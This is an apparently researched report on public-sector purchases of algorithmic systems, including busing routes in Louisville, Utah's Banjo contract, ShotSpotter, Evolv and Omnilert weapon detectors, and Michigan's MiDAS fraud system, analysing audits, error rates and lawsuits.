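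On that day, 68 percent of the morning arrivals with GPS data came after the bell. Some of those readings may be false, because the district had not set up the tracking zones around schools properly, but Prismatic thought it unlikely that all of them were. In March 2022 the district had proposed changing times and routes at a small number of schools that August, but it then decided to make all the changes at once in 2023. The smaller start could have been a pilot, with real buses and few enough schools for staff to fix the routes by hand.

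### AlphaRoute's reply

Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* describes AlphaRoute's 16-page response to the audit. The company disputed when it had delivered the routes, how many stops were missing, and whether Prismatic was independent enough to judge.

Prismatic wrote that the district had expected routes in March and May but received the final ones on 17 July. John Hanlon, AlphaRoute's chief executive, told Louisville Public Media that the company had handed over what it intended as the final package in May. He said the district then asked for a new version using data it did not supply until mid-June. An email supports part of his account, showing that a district manager sent AlphaRoute student files on 13 June under the subject line "Data for Alpha Route Final Scenario". Tatia Prieto, Prismatic's founder, replied that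 emails and interviews had led her team to conclude that the May files were incomplete, and that AlphaRoute had shared them so staff could look at the stop locations.

Both accounts may be partly true. The email suggests that the district contributed to the delay, but it does not show that the May routes were ready to drive. A delivery date in the agreement would have given both sides something to measure the delay against.

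The argument over missing stops is harder to resolve. AlphaRoute and the superintendent, Marty Pollio, at first blamed district staff for adding about 5,000 stops to the July plan without allowing for the extra time. Prismatic concluded that staff had needed to add stops because the plan had left out students, including nearly all of those at two schools. Hanlon called this "100% untrue" and said that fewer than 100 students lacked a morning or afternoon stop.

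Prismatic estimated that 5,018 additional stops were necessary, and the actual increase was 5,026. Neither the company nor the district could say how many stops staff had added for each reason, so the close match makes the estimates look more precise than the evidence supports. The two disputed schools account for only 200 of the estimated stops. The largest group, 3,000 stops, was for about 1,500 students whom the district had allowed to stay at their old schools under the new choice plan. Comparing AlphaRoute's July file with the student list that the district sent in June should show which side left those students out. District staff could have similarly compared enrolled riders with stops in July 2023, before the first bus left.

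AlphaRoute's complaint about Prismatic's independence has some merit. Prismatic advises districts on start times and routes, and its report uses the work of a client, Anne Arundel County in Maryland, as a comparison for Louisville. Prieto answered that her firm sells neither algorithms nor routing software, and that it had disclosed the Maryland work in its winning bid. But after she presented the audit, several board members expressed interest in hiring Prismatic to help with the next year's routes. The possible contract is a reason to be cautious about the consultants' judgements, such as their view that Louisville's bus system was no more complex than many others. It matters much less for findings that anyone can check in the files, such as the unsigned forms.

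The district also objected to some of Prieto's statements, but accepted 16 of the 17 recommendations. It rejected the advice to name a manager for each contract, saying that it already did so. It said it was developing a process that would require staff to document their research before a sole-source award. In April 2024 the board voted to cut buses for magnet-school students. Prieto argued that the district would hardly have taken such a drastic step unless AlphaRoute's work had contributed to the trouble. The cuts are weak evidence against the company, because the driver shortage could also explain them.

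### Banjo's missing AI

Utah's attorney general first hired Banjo through a sole-source contract in November 2018. A larger contract followed in June 2019 after a request for proposals, according to the Utah Office of the State Auditor's *Limited Review of Banjo* (2021). KSL's *Audit* gives its value as $20.7 million, though the state may not have paid the full amount. Deseret News reported that the contract described the product, Live Time, as "live artificial intelligence". Banjo claimed it could detect child abductions, active shooters and traffic accidents in real time by combining public feeds with social media and private security data.

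In June 2020 Banjo presented Live Time to a privacy commission convened by the state auditor. The company said it did not use techniques that met the industry definition of AI. The product appeared to be a dashboard that gathered data from 911 centres, police agencies and traffic cameras. Banjo said it had an agreement to collect Twitter data, but the commission saw no evidence of Twitter data in the system.

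Utah held a competition, with evaluators from four state agencies, and still missed this. The evaluators judged the written offers on what vendors claimed. The auditors wrote that other companies might have been able to supply what Live Time actually did, but that the state never considered them on that basis. A competitor that honestly described an ordinary dashboard would have been at a disadvantage.

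Banjo's best advertisement for Live Time was a mock kidnapping. The company told the state that law enforcement took eight hours to find the child and Live Time took eight minutes, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2021). The attorney general's office accepted this result without checking it. The auditors pointed out that a skilled operator could have achieved it without AI. The office could have staged its own mock kidnapping, without telling Banjo when or where, and had two equally skilled teams search the same feeds, with only one team using Live Time. If both teams found the child equally fast, Live Time would have added little.

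Sean Reyes, the attorney general, replied that Banjo was still building and testing the system when the contract was suspended, and that both sides had understood more data sources would be added later. He was right that the review was limited, since Live Time no longer held any Utah data when the auditors examined Banjo's security. But his reply also means that the state knew it was buying an unfinished product, and so had even more reason to check which advertised abilities already existed.

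Because the product was weaker, the auditors thought it much less likely than they had feared that Banjo had obtained sensitive personal information. They still found the connections unsafe, because Banjo's staff ran their own queries directly on the 911 centres' databases and controlled the keys to the encrypted link. Reyes wrote that the review had confirmed that "sensitive PII", or personally identifiable information, "was never shared with Banjo". The Utah Office of the State Auditor had been less definite. It thought some centres had probably given Banjo access to more data than it needed, possibly including sensitive information.

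### The founder's past

The contract collapsed because of revelations about Banjo's founder and chief executive, Damien Patton, not because of how well Live Time worked. In 2020 it emerged that Patton had belonged to the Ku Klux Klan as a teenager and taken part in a drive-by shooting at a Tennessee synagogue, according to Fox 13's *Utah State Auditor says Banjo's claims inconsistent with reality*. Banjo suspended its data collection in Utah that April, and Patton resigned in May. The auditors noted in March 2021 that the company had recently renamed itself safeXai, while KSL reported that it appeared to have disbanded.

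The commission criticised the state for not vetting Banjo's key people adequately, given that they might see sensitive data and influence where police looked. Reyes answered that the purchasing rules required no such investigation. He wrote that his office had nevertheless interviewed Patton's colleagues, technology experts, police and elected officials, and that the records in question were sealed or would not have appeared even in a thorough criminal background check. If he is right, the case is not good evidence that background checks catch this sort of history, although a broader search might have found it.

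In February 2021, more than two years before Los Angeles signed with AllHere, the auditor's office and the commission published twelve purchasing principles, intended particularly for new technologies and young vendors. Under a companion list, buyers should ask for financial statements and, if the company is unprofitable, its financing plan and the status of its investors' commitments.

### Which failures were cheap to prevent

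Several of the same mistakes appear in both audits, although Louisville and Utah bought very different products. The last column of this table is a rough judgement of the effort involved and does not come from either audit.

| Failure | Louisville | Utah | What prevention would have taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first award skipped competition | Staff did no documented research into other firms | A sole-source contract came before the 2019 competition | A few days of market research |
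| The buyer relied on the vendor's account | Nobody verified the references | Nobody verified the mock kidnapping | Phone calls in Louisville, a staged trial in Utah |
| The product was unfinished | AlphaRoute later described its July routes as "about 80% complete" | Banjo was still building Live Time | Dated milestones, with payment held back until the vendor met them |
| Nobody checked the product thoroughly before relying on it | Staff did not fully check the routes for missing stops | Evaluators scored claims instead of performance | A comparison of two lists in Louisville, a demonstration on the state's own data in Utah |

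The phone calls, the list comparison and the delivery dates would have cost almost nothing compared with the contracts. Staging a kidnapping would have taken officers' time, but a small fraction of the $20.7 million would have paid for it. Other safeguards had bigger drawbacks. Phasing in Louisville's new routes would have delayed the savings in drivers that the district badly needed, and more checking would not have fixed the driver shortage.

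The results of a check are also easier to act on when it is done early. By August 2023 Louisville's leaders knew that many buses would be late, but they didn't have enough drivers to go back to the old routes. If another district had given them the same warning before the board approved the new start times that March, they would have had several months to change the plan.

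## Accuracy of gun and weapon detectors after they were bought

Files and interviews revealed the mistakes in Louisville and Utah, but a buyer of a weapon detector also needs to know its error rates. Even accurate rates can mislead when weapons are rare. Suppose that one in 50,000 entries to a building involves a weapon, and that a scanner catches 90 percent of weapons but wrongly flags 5 percent of other entries. Over 50,000 entries, it will raise about 2,500 false alerts and, on average, 0.9 true ones. Its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is therefore about 0.04 percent.

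The vendor can therefore truthfully advertise "90 percent detection" even though the guards find that almost every alert is false. The 90 percent is the share of weapons the scanner detects, not the share of alerts that are correct. Detecting every weapon would hardly change the share of false alerts, because they come from the 49,999 people who aren't carrying one. For half the alerts to be correct, the scanner would have to flag fewer than one in 55,000 harmless entries, instead of one in 20.

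A buyer should ask for the false-alert rate, measured at the same sensitivity setting as the detection rate, and apply it to its own number of visitors. Precision figures from other sites are less useful because they depend on how common weapons are there. At a school with 1,000 entries a day, the scanner in the example would produce 50 false alerts daily, while someone would enter armed about once every ten school weeks. Whether that many false alerts is tolerable depends on what happens after an alert. A guard can look inside a bag quickly, but sending armed police takes much longer and can get somebody hurt.

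### The detectors and the companies that sell them

ShotSpotter uses networks of outdoor microphones to locate gunfire. An algorithm flags possible gunshots and locates them by comparing when, and from what direction, the sound reached several sensors. An employee of the vendor then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police, usually within a minute. Evolv Express is a walk-through scanner that uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to estimate the size, shape and composition of objects people are carrying. Omnilert and ZeroEyes sell software that searches security camera images for guns.

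Evolv and SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, are both listed on Nasdaq, so neither is still a startup. According to Evolv's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, outside investors held shares worth about $999 million that June. Omnilert and ZeroEyes were still private companies in 2025. Buyers can read a listed company's audited accounts, but cannot tell from them whether its detector works.

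### Gunshot alerts in Chicago

In 2018, Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract for ShotSpotter. This was a piggyback contract, based on one that Louisville had awarded after a request for proposals. In December 2020, eight months before the contract was due to end, Chicago extended it to August 2023. The city's inspector general did not publish a count of what the alerts had led to until August 2021.

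The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined all 50,176 alerts that sent police to a scene between January 2020 and May 2021, using the outcomes officers had reported. Officers filed a report of a crime that probably involved a gun in 4,556 cases. The report's summary gives this as 9.1 percent of all alerts, but 8,346 alerts had no recorded outcome. Excluding them raises the share to 10.9 percent.

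The higher figure may be fairer because the analysts kept about 8,400 records that dispatchers had tagged as duplicates. Nearly the same number of records had no outcome, so the two groups may largely overlap. However, the analysts also counted every homicide as a gun crime, which favored ShotSpotter. Neither adjustment changes the result much. Officers went to the scene and did not document a gun crime about nine times in ten.

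Most of those visits ended with a catch-all code for miscellaneous police service, which does not show whether the noise was a firework or a shot that left no trace. The inspector general's office therefore concluded only that alerts rarely produced documented evidence of a gun crime, not that the alerts were wrong.

Alerts also affected people nearby. The analysts matched 1,056 alerts to reports of police stops involving 1,740 people. Officers recovered a gun in fewer than two in ten of these stops. Some officers also mentioned the frequency of ShotSpotter alerts in an area when reporting stops that no particular alert had prompted. If many alerts are false, they harm residents of the areas with microphones, and the contract price doesn't include that harm.

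### New York's audit

New York's police had paid $45.4 million for ShotSpotter by June 2023. In 2024, the city's chief financial officer, the comptroller, examined the results in the *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, which covers eight months of alerts. Police confirmed shootings after 20 percent of alerts in July 2022, 17 percent that September, and between 8 and 13 percent in each month from January to June 2023. The auditors did not choose the months at random. They picked July 2022 because ShotSpotter had scored worst that month on the measure in its contract, though July turned out to have the highest share of confirmed alerts of the eight months.

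In June 2023 police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings and judged 47 unfounded, meaning the noise was something else, such as firecrackers. The other 771 were unconfirmed. Officers spent an average of 32 minutes investigating each unconfirmed alert. Together, the unconfirmed and unfounded alerts took up about 427 hours that month, or twice that in officer-hours if two officers responded to each one.

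The audit also contains evidence in ShotSpotter's favour. Officers arrived an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. The police department pointed out that this comparison leaves out the time people take to decide to call. Nobody had called 911 about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, so without the alerts police might have missed about one shooting a day, or heard about it later. This is probably the best measure of the system's benefit to the city, and a buyer could compare it with the 818 other alerts that officers had to check.

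### How ShotSpotter scored above 90 percent

ShotSpotter's contract required it to detect and locate 90 percent of outdoor gunfire, with exceptions for silenced and small-calibre weapons. The police department calculated the score by dividing the number of alerts by the number of alerts plus the shootings that the system had missed or that reviewers had wrongly dismissed. In the first half of 2023, ShotSpotter scored above the required 90 percent in all five boroughs.

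The formula treats every alert as a correct detection, so a false alert cannot lower the score. In February 2022 ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts for Manhattan, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, so its score was 105 divided by 135, or 78 percent, which was a failing score. If it had sent another 165 alerts that month, all for backfiring cars, its score would have risen to 270 divided by 300, or 90 percent, and it would have passed.

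The number of missed shootings is also probably too low, because the police can report a miss only if they learn of the shooting another way. A stricter detection rate would count only confirmed shootings as successes. The audit gives no confirmed count for Manhattan in that month, but if 20 percent of the 105 alerts were confirmed, as in the city's best sampled month, ShotSpotter would have detected 21 of 51 known shootings, or 41 percent. This illustrative rate would be too low if many unconfirmed alerts were real shootings.

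SoundThinking replied that the auditors had used the wrong metrics, according to Urgent Communications' *New York joins cities questioning ShotSpotter costs, benefits*. The main argument in its favor is that an alert can be correct even if police can't confirm it. Someone can fire into the air and leave before officers arrive, and a revolver does not eject casings when fired. The police department also said that officers may find evidence later, but its records include only what they found on the first visit. The department did not collect data on how often officers found evidence later.

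The figures for June 2023 show how much depends on the unconfirmed alerts.

| Treatment of the 771 unconfirmed alerts | Calculation | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All false | 122 ÷ 940 | 13% |
| Left out | 122 ÷ 169 | 72% |
| All real gunfire | 893 ÷ 940 | 95% |

Critics who say that 87 percent of alerts were false are using the top row and assuming that a shot always leaves evidence. The bottom row counts every loud noise as a shot unless officers could prove otherwise. The compromise of leaving out the unconfirmed alerts discards four-fifths of the data, and there is no reason to think the remaining fifth is typical.

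The 911 records make the bottom row harder to believe. The police department counts a shooting as confirmed if somebody reported it to 911, so nobody should have called about the unconfirmed alerts. If all 893 alerts were real shootings, New Yorkers called 911 about only 89 of them, or 10 percent. The Chicago inspector general's report cites a 2016 Brookings Institution study of Washington that found a similar rate, with residents calling 911 about 12.4 percent of shootings. But that study used ShotSpotter's data to count the shootings, so it may rest on the same assumption. The true precision in New York was probably well above 13 percent and well below 95 percent, and the audit cannot narrow the range much further.

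The city could have reduced the uncertainty about how many unconfirmed alerts were gunfire. Investigators could have returned in daylight to a random sample of unconfirmed locations to search for casings, or independent listeners could have classified the recordings without knowing which ones the vendor had labelled as gunfire. The police department could also have recorded when later evidence confirmed an alert. These checks would have cost little compared with the $45 million the city had already spent.

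The auditors recommended a fuller evaluation before any renewal. The police department answered that there was not enough time and that dropping the service might endanger the public. The comptroller later refused to register a further extension, which would have raised the annual fee to $85,097 per square mile. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* bases the refusal mainly on purchasing rules but repeats the complaint that the contract rewards over-reporting.

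### Later evidence and renewals

More accurate alerts would not necessarily reduce crime. The Chicago inspector general's report cites two studies of the sensors' effects. In St. Louis, police responses to reported gunshots rose by 80 percent after sensors were installed, but the study found no significant fall in crime attributable to them. The other study compared 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 and found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests. Neither study shows whether faster responses save wounded people, which is a major reason police give for using the system.

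A more recent University of Chicago study also found faults in the tool. According to The College Fix's *UChicago study on faults of gunshot detection tool faces criticism* (2026), the study's critics say the researchers did not look at gunshots. If the critics are right, the study cannot show how many unconfirmed alerts were real.

Cities still buy gunshot detectors. Detroit's council voted five to four in June 2026 to renew its ShotSpotter contract for $2.1 million, according to WRGA's *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract* (2026). Limited data show that the technology is effective, according to Buchanan's *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (2026). Chicago dropped ShotSpotter in 2024 but has since planned a gunshot detection pilot, which it was revising in 2026, according to CBS News' *City making changes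 to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. The pilot could give the city the evidence of accuracy that its first purchase lacked, if an independent reviewer decides which alerts were real.

### Evolv scanners in the New York subway

New York police tried Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024 and had not signed a contract with the company when the trial ended. They released the results in a four-sentence statement. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 2,749 scans, 118 false alerts, 12 knives and no guns. The false alerts came to 4.29 percent of scans, close to the 5 percent in the example at the start of this section.

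Police declined to say whether the 12 knives were illegal blades or tools that riders may carry. If all 12 were illegal, precision was 12 out of 130 alerts, or about 9 percent. If all of them were permitted, none of the alerts was useful.

The Legal Aid Society, which represents New Yorkers who can't afford a lawyer, called the pilot "objectively a failure". The false alerts support its doubts about using the scanners widely, since the same rate would mean about 43,000 unnecessary searches for every million riders scanned. But finding no guns isn't evidence that the scanner misses them, because if one rider in 50,000 had a gun, there was only about a 5 percent chance that any of the 2,749 scans involved one. The police could have learned more about detection by sending plainclothes officers through with unloaded weapons.

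The statement also left out how long each scan took, how many officers the scanners needed and how many riders refused to be scanned. These figures are much of what a transit system would want to know before buying the scanners, because Evolv sells them partly as a way to save time and staff.

Schools that bought the scanners have similar gaps in their records. In Rockford, Illinois, the school district spent more than $2.5 million to install them at five high schools. NBC Chicago obtained data showing that the scanners found five knives but repeatedly flagged laptops and other harmless items. The data can't show how many weapons got through, or how many students left a knife at home because they knew about the scanners.

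### The Federal Trade Commission's case against Evolv

In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Evolv of deceiving customers. According to the FTC, the company had claimed that its Express scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items, were faster and more accurate than metal detectors, and could cut labour costs by 70 percent. More than 800 schools in 40 states were using the scanners.

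The complaint describes a school where the scanner missed a seven-inch knife in October 2022, and a student was stabbed with it. After officials raised the sensitivity, the false-alarm rate reached 50 percent. Every detector of this kind has this trade-off, because a setting that catches smaller or less distinctive weapons also flags more laptops and water bottles. A salesperson who quotes the detection rate at a high setting and the false-alarm rate at a low one overstates how well the scanner can perform at any single setting. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting to find more knives, but told customers that it would still miss some, raise more false alarms and perhaps require extra staff.

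The other part of the complaint, summarised in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), concerned a test report by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security. Evolv had advertised the report as the work of a "fully independent third party". According to the complaint, Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. A school that asked for independent test results might have received this report and thought it had done its due diligence. It would also have needed to ask who designed the test, who paid for it and who could edit the results.

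Some warning signs were public before the case. In 2022 the BBC reported that Evolv's scanner could not consistently detect guns or bombs. The report was based on documents that the security research firm IPVM had obtained through a freedom of information request (Computing, *FTC moves against AI scanner company over deceptive claims*). Evolv also weakened its advertising claims over time. Truth in Advertising, a consumer watchdog, found that the company had promised "weapons-free zones" in September 2022, "safe zones" that November and "safer zones" a year later. A school could have compared the old and new brochures and asked Evolv what had changed.

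Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a court entered the order on 5 December 2024. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) sets out the terms. Evolv may not make claims about detection, false alarms, speed or labour costs without competent and reliable evidence. It also had to let certain schools cancel their contracts within 60 days of a notice, and those that cancelled owed nothing more once the cancellation took effect. The order did not require refunds.

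The right to cancel covered schools and districts that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded any that had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners more than 45 days after starting to use them. The exclusions seem to assume that these customers knew what they were buying. A month's pilot would certainly reveal false alarms, but so few people bring real weapons that it would reveal little about missed ones unless someone carried test weapons through.

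Two commissioners had doubts about the settlement's cancellation terms. Holyoak (2024) supported the complaint but dissented from these terms, arguing that they created a right that the schools' contracts lacked. Ferguson voted for the whole order but thought the terms put the FTC "on the very edge of its authority". Other buyers may therefore be unable to rely on a regulator to release them from a multi-year contract.

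Of the 65 customers that could cancel, five did. Evolv (2025) presented the 92 percent who stayed as a sign of satisfaction and quoted a Pennsylvania school district that had since bought more scanners. Some customers surely were satisfied, but schools kept their contracts by default, and any that cancelled got no money back and had to find another way to screen students. The figure is therefore better evidence of how hard it was to switch than of how many weapons the scanners catch.

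Evolv said the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products, only past marketing, in a statement carried by SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. The order lets Evolv keep selling the scanner, but the complaint did concern efficacy, since it alleged specific failures to detect weapons. Because the case settled, no court decided how well the scanner works.

### Omnilert at two schools

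Nashville's school district agreed in 2023 to pay $1 million over two years for Omnilert's camera software. In January 2025 a student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School, and the software did not detect the gun. Dave Fraser, Omnilert's chief executive, told Gizmodo that the gun had not been visible to the cameras because of where the shooter was. The district said that when police officers arrived, the software detected their guns, which suggests it was running.

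If Fraser is right, the software may have made no error on the images it received, but the district still got no alert about a gun in its school. A detection rate measured on images of visible guns excludes guns in bags, under jackets and out of the cameras' view, and a student who brings a gun to school will usually hide it until he means to use it. Before buying, the district could have tested whether the software suited the school's cameras by walking through the building with a replica and recording where a camera had a clear view of it.

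Gadget Review's *AI School Gun Detection System Failed to Spot Armed Student* reports that a student wounded at Antioch has sued Omnilert and System Integrations, alleging that they oversold the product. The suit may depend on what the companies told the district about hidden guns and blind spots.

On 20 October 2025, a student was eating crisps with friends after football practice outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, when Omnilert's software flagged the packet as a gun. Police came in eight cars, ordered him to the ground and handcuffed him, as Tom's Hardware's *Cops alerted by AI gun detection system arrest high school student* describes.

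The software was not supposed to summon police by itself. Fraser had told CNN that when it detects a possible gun, it sends a picture and a short video to a person, who verifies that the threat is real. By his account, this human check should catch occasional mistakes such as flagging a crisp packet, but in Baltimore County it did not keep the police away. After reviewing the incident with the schools and the police, county councilman Julian Jones said they all agreed that staff should be retrained every year to follow "appropriate existing protocols", The Baltimore Banner reported. He also said the two agencies had shown him cases in which the software had helped prevent bad outcomes.

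Retraining may help, but the number of alerts also matters. The school system pays $2.6 million over three years for software that searches images from 7,000 cameras. If each camera produced just one false alert a year, staff would have to dismiss about 19 a day, and people who see that many false alarms may stop looking closely or start forwarding them to be safe. The incident and the examples given to Jones don't show the actual rate of false alerts, but the school system could calculate it from a log of every alert and the reviewer's decision.

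Measuring a detector's accuracy requires first deciding what counts as a correct alert. Omnilert's *Real-World Response. Real Customer Experience* promotes a case at an Illinois high school in which the detected firearm turned out to be a replica. Alerting on a realistic replica is reasonable, since nobody could tell it from a real gun on camera. But a vendor that counts replicas as correct alerts will report higher precision than a school that counts only real weapons, even if both use the same log.

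The Federation of American Scientists' *Prioritize Student Safety in K-12 Education By Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails* cites the Baltimore County case and urges states to prohibit or strictly limit school AI that labels objects as weapons. One false alert is weak evidence for a ban because it doesn't show how often false alerts happen. It does show how dangerous a false alert can be when armed officers respond. A school could reduce that danger without waiting for better software by requiring a named person to look at the image before anyone calls the police.

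## Benefits agencies: what lawsuits revealed about purchased systems

People affected by a mistake in a benefits agency's software may not find out until a tax refund goes missing. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a purchased system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to issue fraud findings against tens of thousands of people. The state later reviewed some of those findings and judged 93 percent of the ones it reviewed to be wrong.

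Much of what outsiders know about MiDAS comes from lawsuits. In an American civil case, each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath before trial, a process called discovery. Unlike the reporters who asked for AllHere's bid records, the people who sued over MiDAS got the vendors' contracts, the system's specifications and screen records that showed whether an employee or the computer had taken each step.

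Lawsuits over-represent serious harm, because few people will spend years in court over a small error. They also concentrate on issues the law lets people sue over. Many benefits cases rely on due process, the constitutional rule that the government must give people notice and a chance to object before it takes their property. In such a case, a court can rule that a notice letter was too vague without determining how often the software was right.

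### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan began developing the software in 2011 with established contractors. FAST Enterprises agreed to configure its commercial software for the agency, train staff and produce letter templates, while CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration*. The system cost $52 million, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

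MiDAS applied rules written by people, not learned from data. An earlier ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), describes those rules. The software first compared the benefits a person had received with the pay that employers had reported for that quarter. If an employer had not listed the pay by week, MiDAS divided it equally among the quarter's 13 weeks, a method known as "income spreading". If someone earned $6,500 in five weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight, MiDAS would assign $500 of pay to every week, and the person would seem to have been working while collecting benefits. Khadija Cole, a plaintiff, received a notice stating that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 consecutive weeks.

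After a mismatch, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. People had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by post. If they didn't reply, MiDAS recorded that they had deliberately misled the agency. It also found fraud if they chose "I needed the money" from the list of reasons, or said that someone else had filed or certified the claim for them, even if they denied lying.

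Many people had little chance of seeing the questionnaire. MiDAS went back through six years of claims and sent letters to the last address on file, even when earlier letters to that address had come back undelivered. People who had chosen online correspondence got a generic email that did not mention fraud. Anyone who did not appeal within 30 days had to repay the benefits with interest, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the agency could take the money from tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, the first plaintiff named in the case, received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

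Michigan law defines this kind of fraud as an intentional misrepresentation, but MiDAS had no way to determine intent. Its designers could have discovered this by comparing its rules with the statute, without running the software. Testing the software against the agency's past decisions might have missed the problem, because the agency already treated silence as fraud before it began working with FAST. To catch it, testers would have needed a sample of flagged people, their actual weekly pay records and an investigator to phone them.

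The vendors' share of the blame is therefore hard to determine. CSG recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture", in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought doing so was too harsh on claimants. But CSG cited testimony indicating that the agency alone decided the rules. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's employees had helped write the questionnaires and notices.

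### How many findings were wrong

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The 93 percent error rate comes from a review of only some of them. Government Technology reported that the agency acknowledged falsely accusing about 20,000 people while MiDAS was operating "without human backup". If those were the errors found in the first review, it covered about 21,500 cases. At the time, the agency was reviewing about 28,000 more findings in which employees had played some part. The error rate among those was lower but still significant.

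The 93 percent figure therefore should not be applied to every MiDAS finding. Doing so would give about 50,000 false accusations, well above the roughly 40,000 estimated by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The AI Incident Database's *Fast Enterprises* page gives lower figures of over 34,000 people and an 85 percent error rate.

Some of the disagreement is over what counts as automatic. In the case of another plaintiff, Hyon Pak, an employee entered answers Pak had given on paper two years earlier and opened a fraud investigation, which the computer closed about four hours later. An agency witness testified that she saw no sign of automatic adjudication in his file. The agency estimated that about 14.8 percent of fraud determinations in the period were potentially automatic, while a state spreadsheet listed 67,740 people whose cases had involved MiDAS in some way.

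A wrong finding of fraud also did not always mean the person had been entitled to the money. The reviewers overturned every finding based only on a failure to respond. Two of the five people who sued the vendors, Cole and Kristen Mendyk, later admitted fraud in agreements with the agency, although both were going through bankruptcy and may have had other reasons to settle. The 93 percent is best read as the share of reviewed accusations that the agency could not support, which is still very high for a system that could take money from people's wages.

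The agency had warnings while the system was running. In April 2014 an administrative law judge, who hears appeals of agency decisions, blamed one fraud finding on "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system", Government Technology reported. Automatic findings continued for another 15 months. The state's Auditor General later found that only 8 percent of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Michigan Public (2016). People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't, so that figure does not measure the system's overall accuracy. But a manager who tracked the results of appeals each month would have had good reason to stop and investigate.

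### Who paid for MiDAS

The first suit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, began in April 2015 and named state officials. The agency turned off automatic fraud findings that August. In its February 2017 settlement, it agreed to review past findings and make sure claimants heard about accusations and could respond. The plaintiffs had not asked for damages, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017).

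Compensation came from a separate class action against the agency, *Bauserman*. The state agreed in October 2022 to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The settlement covered about 3,200 people, about 8 percent of the estimated 40,000, so the average payment was at most $6,250 before lawyers' fees. The judge told the lawyers that they had won full compensation for the people they were able to represent within limits set by the Michigan Supreme Court, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). The Legislature had set aside public money to pay the settlement.

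The third suit, filed in March 2017, was against the vendors and agency employees. FAST and CSG argued that the Constitution limits governments, not private companies. The court disagreed because the two companies' employees had worked alongside state staff, used state email addresses and answered to a state manager. It also noted that holding public contracts alone does not make a company liable for constitutional violations. A startup that sells a finished product by subscription and is less involved in the agency's daily work might therefore be harder to sue than FAST was.

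In December 2020 the court refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had affected. It found strong evidence that the system's procedures fell short of basic due process, but the faults had harmed people in different ways. Some had received confusing notices, for example, while others had received none. By 2022 only four plaintiffs remained. An appeals court ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* that two agency supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly established that the notices and appeal process these four received were unlawful. The state had not cut off benefits that any of the four were still receiving, and it had collected from them months or years later.

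The vendors settled in January 2024 (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). The four plaintiffs received $180,000 in total (InsuranceNewsNet, *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*). Both companies said they would have won at trial. FAST also said the plaintiffs had conceded that it was not responsible for their alleged harms, but no court ruled on that question.

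The vendors paid less than 1 percent of the $20.18 million in the two money settlements, not counting their own legal costs. An indemnification clause might have shifted more of the cost to them, but Michigan would still have had to show that the vendors' work, not the agency's own rules, caused the loss.

Michigan also kept using FAST. Bridge Michigan (2021) reported that the state extended the company's contract for $4.28 million in autumn 2020. The agency could not easily stop paying unemployment benefits while it bought a new system, and in January 2024 it did not expect a replacement to be fully working until 2025.

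In May 2025 a judge approved a $55 million settlement between the same agency and people who said it had clawed back pandemic benefits without notice, according to Danielle Ferguson's *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal* (2025). The settlement did not compensate people for the earlier fraud findings. But the complaint about notice resembles earlier ones, which suggests that replacing the vendor would not have fixed everything.

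### Tennessee's Medicaid system

In 2012, Tennessee began buying a new system, TEDS, for TennCare, its Medicaid health insurance program. Deloitte, a large consulting firm, designed and built it. The system was not ready when new federal eligibility rules took effect in January 2014, and the state did not launch it until 2019. Gizmodo's *Judge Rules $400 Million Algorithmic System Illegally Denied Thousands of People's Medicaid* puts the cost at more than $400 million, shared between Deloitte and other contractors. According to an investigation cited by WPLN, a Nashville radio station, about $823 million of Deloitte's income from such programs came from Tennessee. The higher figure may cover more work or more years.

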